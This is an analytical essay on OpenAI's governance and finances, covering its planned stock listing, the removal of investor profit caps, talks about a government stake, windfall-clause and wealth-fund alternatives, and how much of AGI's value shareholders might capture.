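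This kind of influence is hard to measure because it leaves no record of a vote or veto. OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. On 18 August, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its model training while it adopted new safeguards. It accepted a delay to its most important product, a model called Astra, even though it was about to ask investors for $30 billion. However, it restarted its largest training run ten days later, on 28 August. A second attack would also have badly hurt fundraising, so in this case investors may have wanted some caution too.

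### What public shareholders would add

Friar described the listing to staff as "another fundraise". If the listing goes ahead in the first half of 2027, OpenAI will be able to raise money from millions of people and funds. It will then depend less on a few giant companies, and no single public shareholder could threaten to withhold $20 billion.

Public shareholders would put pressure on OpenAI mainly by selling. Suppose OpenAI pays its staff $10 billion a year in shares. If the share price falls by half, it has to issue twice as many shares to pay them the same amount, which dilutes other shareholders. Shares that employees already own lose half their value, and some employees may leave for a rival. Raising money by selling new shares also becomes more expensive.

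Today, OpenAI's valuation changes only when it sells shares, so the committee can delay a model without an immediate public drop in the company's value. After a listing, the share price could fall within minutes of the news. If a three-month delay cut 5 percent from a $1.25 trillion company, shareholders would lose more than $60 billion on paper in a day. The directors may not consider that loss when they make a safety decision, but they would know about it. If the board dismissed Altman, the market would react before the board had finished drafting its explanation.

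The vote on removing directors, by contrast, would probably become even harder to win. In Delaware, these votes usually count all shares, including those whose owners don't vote, and small shareholders often don't vote. If OpenAI follows that rule, and the Foundation has 20 percent of the shares and opposes a removal, the removal fails when the owners of another 14 percent don't vote.

Public shareholders would get more information, since a listed company has to publish regular accounts and can face lawsuits if it misleads buyers of its shares. They would also need a much smaller holding to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and mission, although the first court ruling on that duty suggests such cases will be hard to win.

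Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares will keep their powers and the committee will keep its contractual rights after the listing. The company can't weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval and notice to the attorneys general. It is less clear what protects the committee's contract, which OpenAI hasn't published. California is entitled to see any material amendment promptly, but the memorandum doesn't require the state's consent.

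A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for grants, and selling them would reduce its votes. The effect would be small at first. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, selling enough to cover its $25 billion commitment would take its stake from about 22 percent to 20 percent, and the support that other shareholders need to remove a director would fall from 85 to 83 percent. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint every director no matter how few ordinary shares it had left.

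## Whether OpenAI shares would capture the value of AGI

Even without a cap, shareholders might collect only a small part of what AGI is worth. Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of technological advances in US business between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the inventions or improved on them, prices fell, and customers kept nearly all the rest.

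### From invention to dividend

Suppose AGI makes the world better off by $20 trillion a year, about a sixth of what the world now produces. OpenAI might be one of five equal AGI companies that together capture Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, or it might capture all 2.2 percent alone. With a decisive lead, it might capture far more, and the table uses 25 percent as an illustration. In every case, OpenAI pays the 21 percent US federal corporate tax rate and reinvests half of what remains.

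| Each year | One of five companies | Only AGI company, 2.2 percent | Decisive lead, 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $88 billion | $440 billion | $5 trillion |
| Profit after tax | $70 billion | $348 billion | $3.95 trillion |
| Payout to all shareholders | $35 billion | $174 billion | about $2 trillion |
| Payout to a holder of 1 percent | $0.35 billion | $1.7 billion | $20 billion |

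At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, a 1 percent stake costs $12.5 billion. If OpenAI were one of five equal competitors, the stake would pay less than 3 percent of that a year, a poor return on such a risky investment. If OpenAI had a decisive lead, the stake would pay back its price in under eight months. If OpenAI had no equals but captured only 2.2 percent of the $20 trillion, the stake would still pay about 14 percent a year.

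The old caps would have mattered mainly if OpenAI had a decisive lead. With that lead, it could have paid off $300 billion of capped claims in about two months. As one of five competing companies, it would have needed nearly nine years, or longer if the caps kept rising. So removing the caps was worth a great deal to investors who expect OpenAI to pull far ahead, and much less to those who expect a crowded market.

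Nordhaus's estimate may be a poor guide to AGI. It is an average over half a century of inventions, most of which rivals could eventually copy. A company with AGI could use it for AI research and perhaps improve its own systems too fast for rivals to catch up. It could also stop selling access and use AGI to design drugs or write software in competition with its former customers. Nordhaus also counted only profits beyond a normal return on capital, so a company with a trillion dollars' worth of data centers would earn more than his percentage suggests.

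But OpenAI no longer has such a lead. In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a $965 billion valuation, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to PitchBook. If several companies reach AGI at about the same time, competition will probably spread the benefits more than any cap could. Customers would benefit from low prices, but that would do little to help people who had lost their income to the same technology.

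OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion, so one of Microsoft's claims on OpenAI still has a cap. PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach that limit around 2028. OpenAI's infrastructure obligations are much larger, at $1.15 trillion, or about 33 times its expected 2026 revenue. PitchBook (2026) pointed out in a separate note that these obligations are fixed, whatever OpenAI's revenue turns out to be. If AGI arrives soon, the computing power could be worth far more than OpenAI agreed to pay for it, but if AGI arrives late, OpenAI's suppliers will be paid while its shareholders are still waiting for returns from AGI.

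Shareholders also have no right to a dividend until the directors declare one, and a company with AGI might have such good uses for its profits that it paid no dividends for years. But shareholders can sell their shares, whereas holders of capped claims needed OpenAI's consent to sell, and the cap limited the price. Once OpenAI lists, shareholders will be able to sell at a price that reflects hopes for AGI, and the buyers will take on the risk that the profits never arrive.

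### OpenAI's warning about money after AGI

OpenAI used to warn investors that a return might not mean much even if they got one. It advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which Microsoft invested. It also cautioned that they might be unable to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI put the advice about donations on its website too, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*.

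The warning had an ordinary legal use, since an investor who had accepted it would struggle to argue later that OpenAI had promised a profit. But that doesn't explain the line about money after AGI, which is unusual in a legal warning. The Aestas, LLC agreement, which covers employees' stakes, has the warning about profits on its first page but not the line about money.

OpenAI's current description of its structure contains neither. It now emphasizes that everyone owns stock that "grows in value with OpenAI Group's success". Altman apparently still has similar doubts. In 2026 he told employees that progress on self-improving AI might delay the stock market listing, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways" and OpenAI might have good reasons to be private while that happened. In *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, The Decoder suspected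 a simpler motive: OpenAI was losing money and Anthropic's growth looked stronger.

The warning's implications for investors depend on why money's role would change. AGI might make most things so cheap that a second $30 billion would buy an investor little that the first had not. A cap would then deprive investors of almost nothing they cared about. The public would also lose less from the cap's removal, because the charity would have fewer problems left to spend its trillions on.

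AGI could just as easily make money more important. If machines did nearly all paid work, people would have to live on what they owned or what others gave them. Land, energy and political influence would still be scarce, and the owners of AGI companies could outbid everyone else for them. Whether investors' claims are capped would matter most in this case.

Shares might also stop paying anything if a government seized the systems or if whoever controlled them stopped obeying the courts. Capped and uncapped claims would then both be worthless. An investor who puts the chance of this at 40 percent should value both kinds of claim 40 percent lower, so the ratio of their values stays the same.

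However, the risk of losing a claim probably grows with its size. Few governments would break a contract to recover $30 billion, but many would be tempted to if one shareholder stood to collect $5 trillion. Each dollar owed under a capped claim might therefore have been safer.

### The government's claim on the profits

The US government will tax OpenAI's profits whatever the owners agree among themselves. OpenAI's past losses will reduce its tax bill for a while, but if it had the decisive lead in the example, it would eventually owe about $1 trillion a year. Congress could also raise the tax rate, and would probably face strong pressure to do so if one company earned that much while people lost their jobs.

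Nationalization would go further, in effect capping shareholders' returns at the share price on the day of the takeover. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and courts usually base this on the market value at the time. If the government took over OpenAI at a valuation of $2 trillion, a year before AGI began to earn $5 trillion annually, shareholders would get a good price by today's standards but none of the later profits.

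A government can also limit profits without owning a stake in a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that banned foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for most of the month. These were the first US export controls on an AI model, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware). The department lifted them after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards.

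OpenAI had a similar experience with its GPT-5.6 models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release them without prior approval, and OpenAI at first limited them to selected partners. It released them to the public on 9 July after making "many changes", which Altman did not describe (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

Delays of a few weeks probably cost shareholders little. But AGI would be a much bigger security concern, and a government that worried about a model's hacking skills might bar a company from selling AGI abroad. OpenAI could then be unable to sell it to most of the world, even with a decisive technical lead.

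A government that can block sales can also demand a share of the revenue. AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling chips to China in return for export licenses. A charge like that comes out before shareholders receive anything. If OpenAI had a profit margin of 30 percent, giving up 15 percent of its revenue would halve its profits.

### The talks about a 5 percent stake

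Altman offered the government part of OpenAI well before the dispute over GPT-5.6. He first raised the idea with the Trump administration in early 2025. According to Semafor, he had in mind a cross between Trump Accounts, which are government-backed investment accounts for children, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold donated shares.

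Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much more ambitious plan on 2 June. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Altman met Sanders soon afterward (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump said that month that he was also looking for ways to give the public a stake. Industry sources expected companies to donate between 1 and 5 percent under the voluntary plan that OpenAI and the administration were discussing (Fortune, 2026).

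In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Altman wanted every leading US AI developer to contribute the same share, though Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. A source told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026), and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress.

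The talks had produced no publicly known agreement, law or transfer of shares by early December, though private discussions may have continued. Altman had told CNBC on 9 July that there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports. OpenAI's planned listing would give both sides a reason to settle the question soon, because a donation would dilute anyone who had already bought shares.

A 5 percent government stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, or roughly $125 per American. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, Alaska's fund held $91.2 billion at the end of May. That is more than $120,000 per resident. If OpenAI became worth $20 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American. At that valuation, the conversion would shift $10.2 trillion from the charity to other owners, about ten times the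 value of the government's stake, even if all the old caps had risen by 20 percent a year.

If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, every existing shareholder's stake would shrink. The Foundation's would fall from about 22 percent to 21 percent, so more than a fifth of the donation would come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public.

Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. Axios added that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The concern is fair, but corporate tax already gives the government an interest in OpenAI's success. In the decisive-lead example, it would collect about $1 trillion a year in tax and only $100 billion from a 5 percent stake. The conflict is probably sharper today, because OpenAI makes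 losses and owes little tax, whereas a shareholder gains as soon as the share price rises.

A 5 percent stake could also draw the government into rescuing OpenAI, and taxpayers could then have to cover much more than 5 percent of its losses. The Decoder noted that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested government support in late 2025 and quickly withdrew the suggestion. Altman said then that "the market, not the government" would deal with OpenAI's bets if they were wrong.

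Supporters of a government stake in OpenAI can point to Intel. The government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker in August 2025, and the share price had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026. But the government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits, according to Fortune (2026). The government's stakes in private companies are hard for the public to follow, because those companies do not file with the securities regulator. Until OpenAI goes public, a stake in it could be hard to follow for the same reason.

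### Other ways to share very large profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed another substitute. AI companies would promise, before anyone knew which of them would earn extremely large profits, to give away part of those profits. Such a promise costs little when success looks unlikely, which is also why OpenAI could offer its caps so easily in 2019. The threshold would depend on world output. If it were 1 percent, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits reached about $1.2 trillion.

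The table compares this proposal with OpenAI's old caps and the other main options.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Threshold | Who enforces it | Can OpenAI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old caps | investors and employees | about $300 billion in total, possibly rising | the charity and the attorneys general | yes, if the charity and the holders agree |
| Windfall Clause | all shareholders | for example, yearly profit of 1 percent of world output | the other party to the contract, in court | only if that party agrees |
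| Public wealth fund | all shareholders, through dilution | none | the fund, as a shareholder | no, but Congress could change the fund |
| Corporate tax | all shareholders, through lower profits | any taxable profit | the tax authorities | no, but it can lobby Congress |
| The Foundation's shares | no separate payment; the Foundation owns part of the company | none, except for the warrant | the Foundation and the attorneys general | no, but new shares dilute them |

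A windfall clause would take much less from investors than the caps would have. If OpenAI had to give away 20 percent of its profit above $1.2 trillion, it would donate $760 billion a year in the example's decisive-lead case and nothing in the other two. Under the old terms, once all holders had reached their caps, the charity would have received the entire $2 trillion payout.

But the clause fixes some weaknesses of the caps. Raising more money from investors wouldn't push the threshold up, and reinvesting profits wouldn't postpone the donation, because the formula is based on the company's earnings. A company might respond by moving profits into subsidiaries or making its costs look higher, as companies do to avoid tax.

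A windfall clause would be harder to remove if OpenAI made the promise to a party that had no ties to the company and did not need OpenAI to raise money. The charity's board, for example, agreed to exchange its right to above-cap profits when investors wanted that right gone.

Sanders's plan would raise far more for the public than a donated 5 percent. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Investors would lose half their stake however profitable OpenAI became, whereas the profit caps took nothing from them until they had made a large return. The Foundation's stake would also fall by half, to about 11 percent, unless Congress exempted it. Since ordinary OpenAI shares don't carry the power to appoint directors, the fund would have little say over the company unless the law overrode the Foundation's rights.

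How secure a public fund is depends on the law that created it. Alaska created its fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, which makes it hard for politicians to spend the savings. If Congress set up a national AI fund by ordinary law, a later Congress could spend the money on something else or sell the shares. Taxes are insecure in the same way, because a later government can cut them.

These options also help different people. OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, and its charity can fund a hospital in Nigeria as easily as one in California. A US tax or wealth fund would mostly benefit Americans, although people everywhere would lose work to AGI and pay for its services. If the United States collected more of the profits and the charity less, most of the world would probably be worse off.

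### Would uncapped claims matter after AGI?

If OpenAI had the decisive lead in the example, an investor with 1 percent of the company would receive $20 billion a year. Microsoft, which may own about 23 percent after recent share sales, would receive about $450 billion a year. Owners that rich could buy media companies, fund politicians in many countries and invest in whatever AGI made valuable next. They might gain great power over society without choosing a single director of OpenAI. A cap would have sent most of this money to a charity, though a charity spending $2 trillion a year would also be alarmingly powerful if nobody supervised it well.

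The opposing argument is that power over AGI itself would matter more than a right to its profits. Whoever runs OpenAI decides what the systems do, who can use them and at what price. If the directors sold AGI at cost, an uncapped share would pay nothing. When setting prices, the directors must consider shareholders' interests, but they don't have to put those interests first. If a few executives had AGI systems that obeyed only them, they could use those systems to seize power even if investors' dividends were limited.

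This argument is persuasive for the most extreme outcomes, in which a small group could ignore shareholders and courts. It is weaker if AGI arrives gradually, while companies still pay dividends and courts still enforce contracts. People who received trillions in profits could then use some of the money to gain control of other companies and their AI systems.

Investors' expectations also affect OpenAI before anyone knows which of these futures will happen. An investor like SoftBank, which is counting on unlimited returns, has reason to push for rapid growth now, even if money turns out to be nearly useless after AGI.
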